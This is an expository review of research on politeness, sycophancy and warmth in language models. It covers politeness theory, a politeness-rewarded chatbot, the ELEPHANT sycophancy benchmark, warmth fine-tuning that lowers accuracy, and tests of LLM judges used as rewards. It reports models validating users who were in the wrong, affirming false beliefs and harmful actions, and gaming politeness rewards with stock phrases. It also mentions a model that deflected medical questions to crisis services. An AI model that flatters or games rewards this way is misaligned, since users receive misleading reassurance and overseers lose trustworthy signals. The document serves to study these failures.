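In Brown and Levinson's account, everyone has positive face, the wish for other people's approval, and negative face, the wish to act without imposition. Many ordinary remarks threaten one or the other. Criticism threatens the listener's positive face. A request threatens their negative face because it puts pressure on them to do something. An offer does too, because they have to accept or refuse it.

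Speakers can soften a threat in several ways, and the theory ranks these by how serious a threat each one suits. Walker, Cahn and Whittaker (1997), in *Improvising Linguistic Style*, turned the ranking into a program that writes lines for computer characters. It estimates the threat Θ as a simple sum:

Θ = D + P + R

D is the social distance between speaker and listener, P is the listener's power over the speaker, and R is how much the act imposes. Each runs from 0 to 50. Walker and colleagues tried the program on a scene from *Casablanca* in which Victor Laszlo orders two glasses of Cointreau from a waiter, Emil.

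| Strategy | Threat | How Laszlo might order |
|---|---|---|
| Ask directly | 0–50 | "Bring us two cointreaux." |
| Appeal to the waiter's wish for approval | 51–80 | "Hey Emil, my man, bring us two cointreaux." |
| Respect his wish for autonomy | 81–120 | "Can you bring us two cointreaux?" |
| Hint | 121–150 | "Someone hasn't brought us two cointreaux." |

For the gravest threats, Brown and Levinson add the option of saying nothing at all.

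The program gives every request for action an R of 45. Suppose Laszlo and Emil are old friends, with a distance of 4, and Emil has no power over him. The threat is 49, so Laszlo says, "Bring us two cointreaux." If distance and power are both 40, the threat rises to 125, and Laszlo asks, "You wouldn't want to bring us two cointreaux, would you?" A threat that high calls for a hint, but the program sometimes uses autonomy-respecting wording instead. This wording might suit a favor asked of an intimidating stranger, but coming from a customer in a café, it makes Laszlo sound like "a wimp", as Walker and colleagues put it. His distraught voice and the waiter's rude replies contribute too. Under the theory, wording should fit the situation, so too much politeness is a mistake.

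The sum leaves out people's obligations. Dutt, Joshi and Rosé (2020), in *Keeping Up Appearances*, point out that a teacher who assigns homework does not threaten even reluctant students' negative face, because assigning homework is part of the teacher's job. Bringing drinks is part of Emil's job, so 45 is probably too high for Laszlo's request. Walker and colleagues also concede that R should depend on what the speaker wants, since asking for the salt imposes less than asking for five dollars.

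A more basic objection is that the theory is ethnocentric and rooted in individualistic Western ideas of interaction. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this criticism in *ELEPHANT*, a test for sycophancy based on the theory. Japanese speakers, for example, choose verb endings to suit their relationship with the listener even when they remark on the weather, which threatens nobody's face. Walker and colleagues' account suggests the reply that Brown and Levinson drew on observations from many cultures, and that cultural norms help set D, P and R, so anyone who applies the theory has to find the right values for each culture. This reply explains why the same request is more intrusive in some countries than in others, but it doesn't address the possibility that politeness in some cultures is mainly about something other than approval and autonomy.

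### A classifier that liked "sir"

*Polite Dialogue Generation Without Parallel Data* (Niu and Bansal, 2018) describes Polite-RL, a small chatbot trained with a politeness classifier as its reward. This design turns politeness theory into a score.

Niu and Bansal trained the classifier on requests between Wikipedia editors and between users of Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. Based on human ratings, 2,740 of the requests were labeled "polite" and 2,740 "rude". When they trained the classifier only on Wikipedia requests, it labeled 85.0% of new Wikipedia requests correctly but only 70.2% of Stack Exchange requests. The chatbot learned from film scripts, which are unlike the requests from either source.

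In training, the chatbot read two lines of a script and wrote the next one. Training minimized

L = −log p(y*) − 2(R − 0.5) · log p(y)

Here y* is the line in the script, y is the chatbot's own line, p is the probability that the chatbot gives a line, and R is the classifier's estimated probability that y is polite. The first term teaches the chatbot to imitate the script. The second makes its own line more likely if R is above 0.5 and less likely if R is below. Niu and Bansal also tried rewarding a line only when it was more polite than the chatbot's usual answer. The replies were worse, and they suspect that this method leads to a few very generic, very polite replies.

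Two crowdworkers rated replies to 300 conversations on five-point scales. Niu and Bansal included a system that could only choose from ten stock sentences, such as "thanks.", "nice." and "no problem."

| System | Classifier's score | Politeness (people) | Dialogue quality (people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before politeness training | 0.49 | 3.11 | 3.42 |
| Polite-RL | 0.61 | 3.50 | 3.54 |
| Ten stock sentences | 0.93 | 3.66 | 2.99 |

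Polite-RL achieved its aim. People rated it significantly more polite, and its dialogue quality did not suffer. Agreement between raters was moderate for politeness (a kappa of 0.46) and lower for quality (0.35). But the stock sentences got the highest politeness scores of all six systems, from both the classifier and people. Raters marked them down only on quality. A policy optimized strongly enough for either politeness score could therefore learn to say "thanks" to everyone and still score well.

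Niu and Bansal also measured how much each word in a reply affected the classifier's score. Words such as "sir", "sorry" and "smart" had large effects, and these are reasonable signs of respectful address, apology and deference. Oddly, though, the classifier gave "they were in a car accident" a 0.10 probability of being polite and "excuse me, does that flask belong to this man?" only 0.03. The Polite-RL policy also made mistakes. When one line described a man's lips stretching into a smile, it answered "your lips are so beautiful", which complimented the wrong person.

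The classifier's only input is the reply. It has no information about who is speaking to whom, so it cannot account for D or P, and it can account for R only as far as the wording reveals it. "Sir" would raise the score whether a soldier said it to a colonel or a man said it to his brother, who would probably take it as mockery. Niu and Bansal knew that politeness can be out of place, and give the example of answering "What's your name?" with "Thanks for asking! My humble name is". In their system, only the imitation term discouraged such replies.

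The reward also changes what the policy controls. Walker and colleagues' program receives the speech act as an input and chooses only the wording, so Laszlo orders his drinks whether or not he speaks politely. Polite-RL's policy chooses the speech act too. If someone asks whether their business plan is sound and it isn't, politeness theory describes polite ways to say so, but a policy rewarded for polite replies can more easily praise the plan.

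Dutt and colleagues argue that models trained only to separate polite from impolite text mostly learn overt markers. They label each remark by whose face it affects, which kind of face, and whether the remark raises or attacks that face. Two of them coded 296 conversations in which one person tried to persuade another to donate to charity, and their agreement reached a kappa of 0.85 after five revisions of the scheme. People who went on to donate raised the persuader's face in 36% of their remarks, compared with 21% for those who didn't. Some of that difference follows from the coding scheme, because agreeing to a request counts as raising the other person's face. A model that used the conversation so far predicted the labels with an F1 score of only about 0.6, so keeping more of the theory made remarks harder to score.

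### When saving face is the fault

*ELEPHANT* treats politeness toward the user as a possible failing. Earlier tests of sycophancy mostly checked whether a model would agree with a false statement, such as "Nice is the capital of France", but people who want advice seldom state a belief that can be checked. Cheng and colleagues therefore define social sycophancy as excessive preservation of the user's face, and measure four kinds.

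| Kind | What the model does | Models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | Reassures users that their feelings or views are justified | 72% | 22% |
| Indirectness | Hedges or makes vague suggestions instead of giving clear guidance | 84% | 21% |
| Framing | Accepts a doubtful premise without questioning it | 88% | 60% |
| Moral | Takes the user's side in a conflict, whichever side that is | 48% | no figure |

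The first three rows give averages for 11 models on 3,027 requests for advice, and figures for people who answered the same requests. Cheng and colleagues also used 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people ask strangers whether they behaved badly. The forum's users had judged all these posters to be in the wrong, yet on average the models preserved the posters' face 46 percentage points more often than human commenters did. On 3,777 statements that rest on an assumption, such as "I think my partner doesn't care about me", the models did not challenge the assumption 86% of the time.

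The moral measure improved between versions of the benchmark. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) faulted a model for clearing someone the forum had blamed, but such a model might just have different morals from Reddit's. For the published version, the researchers took 1,591 conflicts, had GPT-4o retell each one from the other party's point of view, and checked whether a model cleared both narrators. The rate of clearing both ranged from 15% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash to 68% for Llama-3-8B. This design also partly answers the cultural objection, since people in most cultures would side with one party. However, someone who thought that neither party had done much wrong would still clear both. The models tested are from 2024 and 2025, and *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks* (Wang, 2026) reports less moral sycophancy in DeepSeek R1, which reasons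 before it answers.

GPT-4o judged whether each reply showed validation, indirectness or acceptance of the user's framing. Three expert annotators checked its judgments by labeling 450 replies, after a pilot round in which they discussed their disagreements. Their kappa was at least 0.70 for each behavior, and GPT-4o matched the majority label at least 83% of the time. These figures are good, but they measure agreement on whether a reply validates the user, not on whether it does so too much. Under the definition, validation is "excessive" relative to how often people offer it, and the people here were strangers answering online, who did so 22% of the time. A close friend might offer it much more often.

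The agreement may not carry over to other judges either. *Sweet Talkers* (Choi, Hao et al., 2026) applied the same scheme to romantic advice from GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash. The share of first replies judged to accept the user's framing was 7 to 50 percentage points higher with Gemini as the judge than with human raters, depending on how the researchers phrased the question.

### One reply, two verdicts

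In one request in *ELEPHANT*, a 32-year-old woman with a baby wanted to be more confident when making friends. A human answer suggested a mother-and-baby group, because she would at least have motherhood in common with the others. DeepSeek's reply began "First of all, I want to validate what you're feeling" and told her it was completely normal. Under EPITOME, the human answer would score 0 because it is plain advice, while DeepSeek's opening would probably earn points. *ELEPHANT* counts DeepSeek's opening, but not the human answer, as validation sycophancy, although Cheng and colleagues allow that affirmation may help in a case like this.

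Indirectness gets the same mixed treatment. Niu and Bansal list it among the politeness strategies their models learned, while *ELEPHANT* counts hedged suggestions against a model. In *Social Sycophancy*, Cheng and colleagues themselves cite research in which people were more likely to take politely worded advice. Hedging could therefore make good advice more effective while raising the sycophancy score.

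Rewarding these markers will tend to produce a model that *ELEPHANT* rates as sycophantic, and penalizing them may only make it curt. Ordinary training data already lean slightly toward the markers. In pairs of replies used to train reward models, 38% of preferred replies to requests for advice contained validation, compared with 33% of rejected ones. The figures for indirectness were 58% and 54%, and framing did not differ significantly. These gaps are small, but Gandhi and colleagues' policies became excessively polite under an LLM judge whose instructions did not mention politeness.

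Using *ELEPHANT* itself as a reward would not solve the problem. For each of the first three kinds, its score is

S = average of (s_model − s_human)

where s is 1 if the reply shows the behavior and 0 if it doesn't, and the ideal is 0. Suppose people validate 22 of 100 users. A model that validates a different 22 gets a perfect score, even though it comforts the wrong people every time. The benchmark was meant for comparing models, and for that purpose the average is informative. It would be a poor target.

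*Verbal Tics in Frontier Language Models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes stock phrases of affirmation from sycophancy. Counting phrases measures surface language, but identifying sycophancy requires comparing what a model endorsed with what the situation warranted. By that standard, the moral measure comes closest to capturing sycophancy, while the validation and indirectness labels are closer to counts of linguistic markers.

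### Rewarding politeness only where it fits

Perhaps the two scores conflict because they ignore context. A reward could score validation higher when the user deserves it and bluntness higher when they need it, much as the best wording under Brown and Levinson's sum depends on the listener. This approach is right in principle, and Cheng and colleagues tested two simple versions of it.

The first was an instruction to be less validating, less indirect and so on "when it is appropriate to do so." Models tended to apply it everywhere or nowhere. With the instruction, GPT-4o validated users 71 percentage points more often than people did, up from 56 points without it. But it accepted the users' framing 58 points less often than people did.

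The second used training. Cheng and colleagues took pairs of replies from Llama-3-8B and taught it to prefer the affirming reply where people had affirmed the user and the other reply where they hadn't. They trained a separate version of the model for each kind of sycophancy. On requests for advice, the gap between the model and people changed as follows:

| Kind | Gap before training | Gap after training |
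|---|---|---|
| Validation | 59 points | −12 points |
| Indirectness | 73 points | −4 points |
| Framing | 30 points | 32 points |

Training on context brought the model's wording much closer to people's but did not change its acceptance of doubtful premises. Even the improvements are hard to interpret, because an average near zero doesn't show that the model learned which users to validate.

Framing may be harder because the relevant context is often missing. When someone writes that they have a "psycho girlfriend", nothing in the message shows whether the description is fair, and the only account comes from the person whose face is at stake. A better reply might ask what has been happening. Cheng and colleagues suggest training models to ask such questions but warn that asking every time would make conversations worse.

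A context-sensitive reward also needs values for distance and power, and nobody has settled what these are between a person and a chatbot. In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a reply to a letter in *Science*, Cheng and colleagues say that the right human baseline depends on the role people expect AI to play. Users treat the same system as an adviser, an editor and an assistant, and an editor ought to find fault more often than an assistant. A developer could choose a role and collect suitable human answers for it. That would make the reward a better measure of tone, but when a user describes a quarrel, the policy would still have only that user's account of it.

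### What affirming answers do to people

The choice between these scores matters mainly if flattery affects users. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether it does in three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. They first found that, across 11 models, replies affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people's replies did. The models approved of 51% of the actions that r/AmITheAsshole had condemned, and 47% of the actions in a set of statements about deception, illegality and other harms.

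In the first two experiments, participants imagined themselves in a conflict where the forum had blamed the person in their position. They read a reply that either affirmed what they had done or disapproved of it. In the third, they discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. Afterward, participants rated on seven-point scales how right they had been and how willing they were to make amends. The table shows how much higher or lower the ratings were after an affirming reply than after a disapproving one.

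| Experiment | People | In the right | Willing to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral wording | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, reply labeled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants also wrote to the other person in the conflict. Of those who had received disapproving replies, 75% apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received affirming ones. One reason may be that affirming replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view.

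These are large effects for a single conversation, but the comparison exaggerates the effect of an ordinary sycophantic chatbot. The experiments had no neutral condition, because people often took neutral replies as approval, so the disapproving replies may account for part of the difference. The experiments also measured participants' intentions and the letters they wrote, not whether anyone made up with a friend. The real conflicts had no forum verdict, so some participants who felt more in the right may have been correct.

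People rated the replies that affirmed them about 9 to 15% higher in quality, trusted the source more, and were 13% more likely to say they would return to it. Many described the affirming models as "objective" or "fair". A reward based on users' ratings would therefore tend to favor sycophancy even if nobody set out to reward politeness. In a letter to *Science* quoted by the blog Simanaitis Says (2026), Shaoshuai Meng calls sycophancy "a predictable by-product of reinforcement signals".

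The first experiment matters most for politeness as a reward, because it varied tone and verdict separately. A flattering verdict made people feel more right and less willing to make amends, but whether the reply was warm and humanlike or neutral and machinelike made no significant difference to either. Models can also deliver a flattering verdict without obvious flattery. According to Stanford (2026), they rarely told users they were "right" and tended to use neutral, academic language. One user had spent two years pretending to a girlfriend to be unemployed, and the model replied that these actions, "while unconventional", seemed to come from a genuine desire to understand the relationship.

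Penalizing warm or hedged wording would therefore miss much of the harm, and a model could keep a kind tone while telling people they were wrong. But training a model's tone may also affect whether it corrects people. In experiments that Wu and colleagues review, models trained to sound warmer also affirmed more false beliefs.

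## Training for warmth and its effect on accuracy

In psychology, warmth is a judgment about whether others' intentions seem good, or in the words of *The neural representation of stereotype content*, "do the members of this group mean well". The stereotype content model, which Susan Fiske and colleagues proposed in 2002, holds that people judge individuals and groups mainly on warmth and on competence, meaning the ability to achieve their goals.

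Later research found two components within warmth. *Extracting the Evaluations of Stereotypes* describes them as sociability (being friendly, open and likeable) and morality (being honest, sincere and trustworthy), and says that morality has more influence on people's impressions. A charming chatbot that misleads people would be sociable but lack morality, the more important component.

### From good intent to friendly wording

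Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested whether making a model warmer makes it less accurate. Their study, published in *Nature* in April, defines a model's warmth as the degree to which its replies lead users to infer positive intent. The definition mentions trustworthiness as well as friendliness and sociability, so as worded it covers both components.

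To make training data, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite, in a warmer style, the 3,667 replies in 1,617 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared. They told it to use empathy, reassurance, validation and informal language, as if it were the user's closest friend, but to keep the facts unchanged. They checked 50 of the rewritten replies against the originals. They then trained five models to imitate the warmer replies: GPT-4o, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32B and two sizes of Llama.

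The researchers measured the result with SocioT Warmth, a score from earlier research. It uses GPT-2, an early language model, to estimate how much more likely a text is to follow "My friend said" than "The stranger said". The score also uses a lover, a mentor and an idol as warm speakers, and an enemy, an examiner and a dictator as cold ones. Scores rose sharply during the first two passes through the training data and then leveled off, so the researchers tested the models from the end of the second pass. Human raters also found the new replies warmer.

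The models were trained with supervised fine-tuning. The researchers used the warmth score to choose a version of each model, but they didn't reward any model for raising it. The experiment therefore can't show what a policy would do under strong optimization pressure on a warmth score, and the models' errors are not reward hacking. It tests the narrower question of whether a model that learns the markers of warmth also becomes less accurate. If the rewriting worked as intended, the models did not learn wrong answers from the training replies. Reinforcement learning might reduce accuracy more, because a policy could find its own ways to sound warm, but it might reduce accuracy less if the reward also covered accuracy.

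### How much accuracy fell

Ibrahim and colleagues tested the models on general knowledge (TriviaQA), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), conspiracy theories (Disinfo) and medicine (MedQA). The original models got between 4% and 35% of answers wrong, depending on the task. Warmth training raised the error rate by 8.6 percentage points on MedQA, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on Disinfo and 4.9 on TriviaQA. The average increase was 7.43 points after adjusting for differences between tasks and models. In an example from the Oxford Internet Institute's summary of the study (2026), a warm model asked whether Hitler escaped to Argentina might begin, "Let's dive into this intriguing piece of history together."

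The researchers also added personal remarks to the questions. When the user expressed sadness, the gap between warm and original models grew to 11.9 points. It shrank to 5.24 points when the user expressed admiration for the model. Anger, happiness and closeness made no significant difference.

When users stated a false belief, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London", the warm models had an error rate 11 percentage points higher than the originals. The gap was already about 7.6 points on questions without a stated belief, so only about 3.4 points reflect a greater tendency to agree with the user (sycophancy).

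The 10 to 30 point rise in error rates given in the abstract fits particular models in particular conditions, which is why these averages look too small beside it. The table shows how many percentage points warmth training added to each model's error rate across the four tasks.

| Model | Plain question | Sad user | Sad user with a false belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 2.3 | 6.9 |
| Llama-70B | 4.8 | 11.5 | 10.2 |
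| Llama-8B | 0.2 | 13.0 | 15.1 |
| Mistral-Small | 15.1 | 9.2 | 13.9 |
| Qwen-32B | 9.7 | 20.8 | 27.5 |

Qwen-32B comes close to 30, while GPT-4o stays below 10 in every column. The best single figure for the effect is 7.43.

### The study's controls

Fine-tuning can damage a model in ways unrelated to tone, so the researchers ran four checks, starting with general ability. The warm models did about as well as the originals on math problems and on multiple-choice questions covering many subjects, except that Llama-8B lost 8.6 points on the multiple-choice test. They also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. These results suggest that the warm models still had most of their knowledge but used it less reliably in open-ended answers.

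Reply length explained little of the increase in errors. Warm replies were shorter, averaging 734 characters against 877, and shorter replies contained slightly more errors. After adjusting for length, warmth training still added 6.99 points to the error rate.

In the most important check, the researchers fine-tuned three of the models to be "cold", using the same conversations with replies rewritten to be direct, concise and emotionally neutral. Changes in error rates ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall, and cold models made fewer errors than warm ones throughout. However, cold replies may differ from warm ones in more than warmth. A concise style might help a model answer factual questions regardless of how warm it is.

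Finally, they asked three of the original models to be warm through a system prompt, a standing instruction given before the conversation. Accuracy fell less, and less consistently, than after training. When false beliefs were present, it fell by as much as 14 points for Qwen-32B and 12 for Llama-70B on some tests, but on plain questions Llama-70B did about 4 points better with the warm prompt.

### The reply

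In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat* (October 2026), Shi and colleagues argue that the training conversations caused much of the loss of accuracy. The ChatGPT conversations often run over many turns, while the tests mostly consist of single factual questions. Training on unsuitable material could lower a model's test scores whatever the tone of that material. The *Nature* study had no model trained on the same conversations in their original wording, so Shi and colleagues added one.

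They used 15,870 conversations from the same source, about ten times as many, and trained three models with about 8 billion parameters each. The table shows the three models' average change in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Test | Original wording | Warm wording |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | −7.0 | −5.7 |
| TriviaQA | −7.0 | −6.7 |
| MedQA | −5.0 | −5.3 |

On average, training on the original wording did about as much harm on these tests as training on the warm wording. This is the best evidence in the reply, but the results varied by model. On TriviaQA, Llama and Qwen lost 4 points more with warm wording, while the third model, from DeepSeek, lost 9 points less.

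#### Fine-tuning that matches the task

The researchers then built a smaller set of 4,803 examples that more closely resembled the tests, on topics including math, medicine and emotional support. In one version, every reply was warm. In the other, called "adaptive," replies were direct about math and law, firm with mistaken users, professional about medicine and safety, and warm only in emotional support.

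Even the uniformly warm version now reduced factual accuracy only slightly, by at most 2 points on TruthfulQA and 3 on TriviaQA. But these models had also gained much less warmth, so they are a poor test of whether warmth reduces accuracy. On CounselBench, where GPT-4o rated the empathy of replies to mental health questions out of 5, warm training on the ChatGPT conversations had raised Llama's score by 0.81 and DeepSeek's by 0.94. The task-matched warm training raised them by 0.14 and 0.09, and lowered Qwen's by 0.39.

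The researchers measured honesty by checking whether a model contradicted its own beliefs under pressure. All three adaptive models scored 7 to 29 points higher than their uniformly warm counterparts. Warmth itself may not explain the gap, because among models trained on the ChatGPT conversations, the warm ones were more honest than those trained on the original wording. The result favors choosing a tone to suit the task.

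#### Prompts and rewards

The reply also tests eight system prompts on two models. GPT-4o-mini solved 91.5% of math problems with a neutral prompt, 84.6% with the *Nature* study's warm prompt, and 90.4% with a prompt that limited warmth to emotional topics. Llama-3.1-8B's math accuracy instead rose from 39.0% to 64.6%, perhaps because the longer prompt helped it organize its reasoning, but its accuracy on medical reasoning fell from 43.4% to 21.7%. Warm prompts can therefore reduce accuracy in these experiments too, depending on the model and the task.

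The closest experiment to a reward for warmth is the one mentioned earlier, which trained a model with an empathy reward based on PERM's. The model's CounselBench rating rose from 3.59 to 3.92, while its accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 35% to 29% and its honesty score from 26% to 20%. Its math performance did not change. These results fit poorly with the title of Shi and colleagues' paper, although the experiment has the same gap they found in the *Nature* study, because they did not train a comparison model with a reward unrelated to empathy.

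#### EMOFACT

To study emotional users more closely, the researchers built EMOFACT. They took 1,664 questions from ten tests and made eight new versions of each by adding a sad, angry, happy or desperate remark before or after it, for a total of 13,312. They tested Llama and the DeepSeek model on these, each in its original form and after both kinds of task-matched training.

Emotional remarks raised the honesty score in all six cases, by 5 to 24 points. In one example, a sad user demands an article proving that the Moon landing was a hoax. The models also agreed with users slightly less often, but their medical reasoning got worse in five of the six cases. The original Llama's score fell from 43% to 29%, partly because it sometimes referred people to crisis services instead of answering. Nearly all of that drop came from remarks placed after the question.

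Emotional remarks did not consistently reduce the warm models' accuracy more than the original models'. On medical reasoning, they lowered warm Llama's accuracy by 4 points and the original Llama's by 14.

### Conflict and mismatch

The two studies found conflicting effects of fine-tuning a model on ChatGPT conversations without making it warmer. In the *Nature* study, cold models stayed about as accurate as before or improved. In the reply, models trained on the original wording became less accurate. Both results could be right, because the experiments differ in important ways.

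| | Ibrahim and colleagues | Shi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models in the main experiment | Five, from Llama-8B to GPT-4o | Three of about 8 billion parameters |
| Training conversations | 1,617, used twice | 15,870, used once |
| Comparison for warm wording | Cold rewriting | Original wording |
| Test of sycophancy | User suggests a wrong answer to a factual question | User states a view on a matter of opinion |

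The reply's models were trained on about five times as much material, so the training had more opportunity to change them. Cold rewriting may also have made the *Nature* study's conversations more suitable for factual questions. Training the same models on cold, original and warm wording would help separate these explanations, but neither study did this.

On sycophancy, the studies mostly measure different things. The reply's version of Llama chose the answer that matched the user's opinion 96% of the time without warmth training, so the test could hardly show that warmth increases agreement. EMOFACT doesn't contradict the *Nature* result about sadness and false beliefs either, because it did not pair emotional remarks with false beliefs on factual questions, and its warm models had gained little warmth.

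The reply gives good reason to doubt that warmth caused all of the 7.43-point loss, but it explains the effect of sadness less well. Unsuitable training conversations should have hurt both the warm and cold versions of Qwen-32B. Yet when users were sad, the warm version lost 21 points of accuracy, while the cold version stayed within a point of the original model.

### Agreeableness instead of good intent

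Some of the loss could have come from making the models agreeable rather than well-meaning. The researchers' definition of warmth includes trustworthiness, but their rewriting mostly added sociable behavior, such as reassurance and validation. SocioT Warmth has a similar bias. Examiners score as cold on it, although an examiner who gives an honest mark may mean well. Honesty is part of warmth in the stereotype content model, so leaving it out is construct underrepresentation.

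Shi and colleagues also found that SocioT Warmth was a poor measure of empathy. Given two replies to the same question, it gave a higher score to the one people had rated more empathic only 31% of the time, compared with 78% for GPT-4o. It scored "Just OK." higher than "That sounds really tough." These results do not make the score useless, because it was built to measure warmth and reply length may distort it. But the *Nature* study's human ratings are better evidence that its models had become warmer.

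Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026), in *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, had 13 small models play 275 characters and used a personality questionnaire to rate how agreeable each character was. In nine of the models, more agreeable characters agreed with users' opinions more often. The correlation was strongest in Llama 3.1 8B, at 0.87.

That figure overstates the practical effect. Llama agreed 36% of the time as an ordinary assistant but only 5% on average when playing a character, and most of the models were less sycophantic in character. The questionnaire also combines avoiding conflict with concern for others. The study supports a link between agreeableness and sycophancy, but it can't show whether concern for others alone would have the same effect.

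### Whether warm people are less accurate too

The loss of accuracy might also be part of warmth itself. Ibrahim and colleagues cite research showing that people soften hard truths and tell white lies to protect their relationships. If human warmth includes this habit, a model that picked it up would have learned warmth correctly, and the developer's mistake would be wanting the model to have that kind of warmth.

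A tendency to tell white lies could explain why the warm models did worse with sad users, but not why they made more errors on plain questions, where nobody's feelings were at stake. A kind friend might praise a bad haircut but would still say that the Earth is round. White lies also fit poorly with the stereotype content model, in which honesty adds to warmth.

Recent evidence suggests that models can be supportive without being sycophantic. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) score sycophancy separately from "calibrated validation", which means acknowledging what users feel without exaggerating it or overriding their choices. If a user says their friends humiliated them for believing the Earth is flat, a good reply expresses sympathy about the humiliation and says the Earth is round.

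Researchers tested eight current models in conversations with a simulated user who kept pressing for agreement. With an ordinary prompt, Gemini 3.8 Flash was sycophantic in 64.4% of the conversations designed to test for sycophancy and failed to validate the user properly in 5.5% of those designed to test validation. A prompt that put accuracy first cut sycophancy to 7.4% but raised validation failures to 41.8%. With a third prompt, which asked for both accuracy and warmth, the rates were 24.9% for sycophancy and 0.9% for validation failures. This third prompt cut sycophancy by roughly half or more in all four models that received it, without making them colder.

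The researchers wrote that prompt to do well on their own scoring rules, so it may work less well elsewhere. It left 5 to 18 points more sycophancy than the accuracy prompt did, so some tradeoff remained. But models became much less sycophantic while staying just as supportive, which shows that lost accuracy is not simply part of warmth. Pulipaka and colleagues cite Goodhart's law in advising against using their judge as a reward.

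## Tests for a construct before and after optimization

Before training, developers who want to use a judge as a reward can test whether its scores respond to the construct in existing replies. During training, the policy produces new replies, so developers have to keep checking that a higher score still means more of the construct.

### Edits that should and shouldn't change the score

A scorer needs two properties. Its verdict should hold when an edit changes only the surface of a reply (invariance), and it should move when an edit changes the construct (sensitivity). Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, define both as probabilities. If J(x) is the judge's verdict on a text x, and T is an edit, then

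S = P[J(Tx) = J(x)], for edits that leave the construct alone

R = P[J(Tx) ≠ J(x)], for edits that change it

A judge that gives every reply the same mark has perfect invariance (S = 1) and no sensitivity (R = 0), while a judge that changes its verdict after any edit has S = 0 and R = 1. Both are useless, but the average of S and R is 0.5 for each, so a single combined score doesn't distinguish them. High invariance alone also doesn't show whether a judge measures the construct.

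For an empathy example, suppose someone writes, "My dad's moving in with us next week. The house is tiny, but I've missed him so much."

| Version | Reply | What the score should do |
|---|---|---|
| Original | "You must be looking forward to having him there, even if it's a squeeze." | |
| Surface edit | "Even if it's a squeeze, you must be looking forward to having him there." | Stay the same |
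| Construct edit | "You must be dreading having him there, especially if it's a squeeze." | Fall |

EPITOME would count all three replies as strong interpretations, so a scorer that applied it perfectly would not detect the construct edit. This matters only if the developer wants the score to measure more than expressed empathy.

Chen and colleagues tested seven LLM judges on a different construct, whether a scientific sentence claims more than its evidence supports. Their construct edits widened a claim, for example by changing "some" to "all", or made it more confident, for example by removing a hedge. The surface edits changed formatting, tone or the order of clauses. One family of models wrote the edits, a second checked them and a third did the judging. Three annotators who didn't know which sentence in each pair was edited decided whether the claim had grown. The researchers dropped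 two types of edit on which the annotators agreed less than 75% of the time, which left 246 construct edits and 96 surface edits. Each judge graded the sentences on a scale, and the researchers turned the grades into verdicts using a cutoff that kept that judge's invariance at 0.90 or above.

On average, the judges kept their verdict after about 19 in 20 surface edits (invariance 0.945), but changed it after fewer than a third of the edits that should have changed it (sensitivity 0.319). The most sensitive judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, reached 0.561. Llama 4 Scout had an invariance of 0.979 and a sensitivity of 0.093, so testing only its consistency would have made it look excellent. The judges were more sensitive to edits that widened a claim (0.383) than to edits that made it more confident (0.262).

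These judges were mostly small or inexpensive models, and stronger ones may do better. But developers often choose inexpensive judges for rewards because the judge has to score every reply the policy writes. The cutoffs also hide small changes in a judge's grade, and a reward based on the raw grade would reflect some of them. And a judge that fails to detect a deleted hedge in a geology paper may still detect that a reply has mistaken longing for dread.

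Repeating the study for empathy would be harder, because it's difficult to write edits whose effect people agree on. Even with scientific claims, the model that wrote the edits kept adding phrases such as "as is well known", and the annotators judged that 67% of the first batch of length edits had changed the claim. With empathy, a longer reply may show more care, and experts often disagree about interpretations. The example about the father works because the post settles which guess is right. Testers can also keep the reply the same and change the post, as EMPA's developers did in effect when they reversed a simulated user's priorities. This test would quickly expose a scorer that hardly uses the post.

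### What else moves the score

Editing a reply tests one change at a time. To find out what else a score correlates with across many ordinary replies, developers can use Campbell and Fiske's multitrait-multimethod table. Suppose experts, recipients and an LLM judge each rate the same replies for empathy, politeness and length. This gives nine sets of ratings and 36 correlations. The table below uses invented figures for two LLM judges and shows, for each, the eight correlations that involve its empathy rating.

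| The judge's empathy rating compared with | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' ratings of empathy | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Recipients' ratings of empathy | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| Experts' ratings of politeness | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Recipients' ratings of politeness | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Experts' ratings of length | 0.20 | 0.65 |
| Recipients' ratings of length | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| The judge's own rating of politeness | 0.30 | 0.75 |
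| The judge's own rating of length | 0.20 | 0.70 |

The first two figures in each column compare ratings of the same trait by different methods, and they should be the highest. Judge A passes this test, but Judge B fails because its empathy rating correlates more strongly with reply length than with any other empathy rating. A developer who checked only agreement with experts might still use Judge B, since its correlation of 0.50 is not far below Judge A's 0.60. But Judge B may agree with the experts only because the longer replies in this sample were more empathic, and a policy trained against it could raise its reward just by writing more. Its empathy rating also has a correlation of 0.75 with its own politeness rating, which suggests a halo effect.

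The table takes a lot of work to fill in, since experts and recipients have to rate several traits that the developer may not care about. Low figures can also come from noisy ratings, so the reliability of each set of ratings matters. If stock phrases sway the experts and recipients, a judge with the same weakness will look better in the table than it is.

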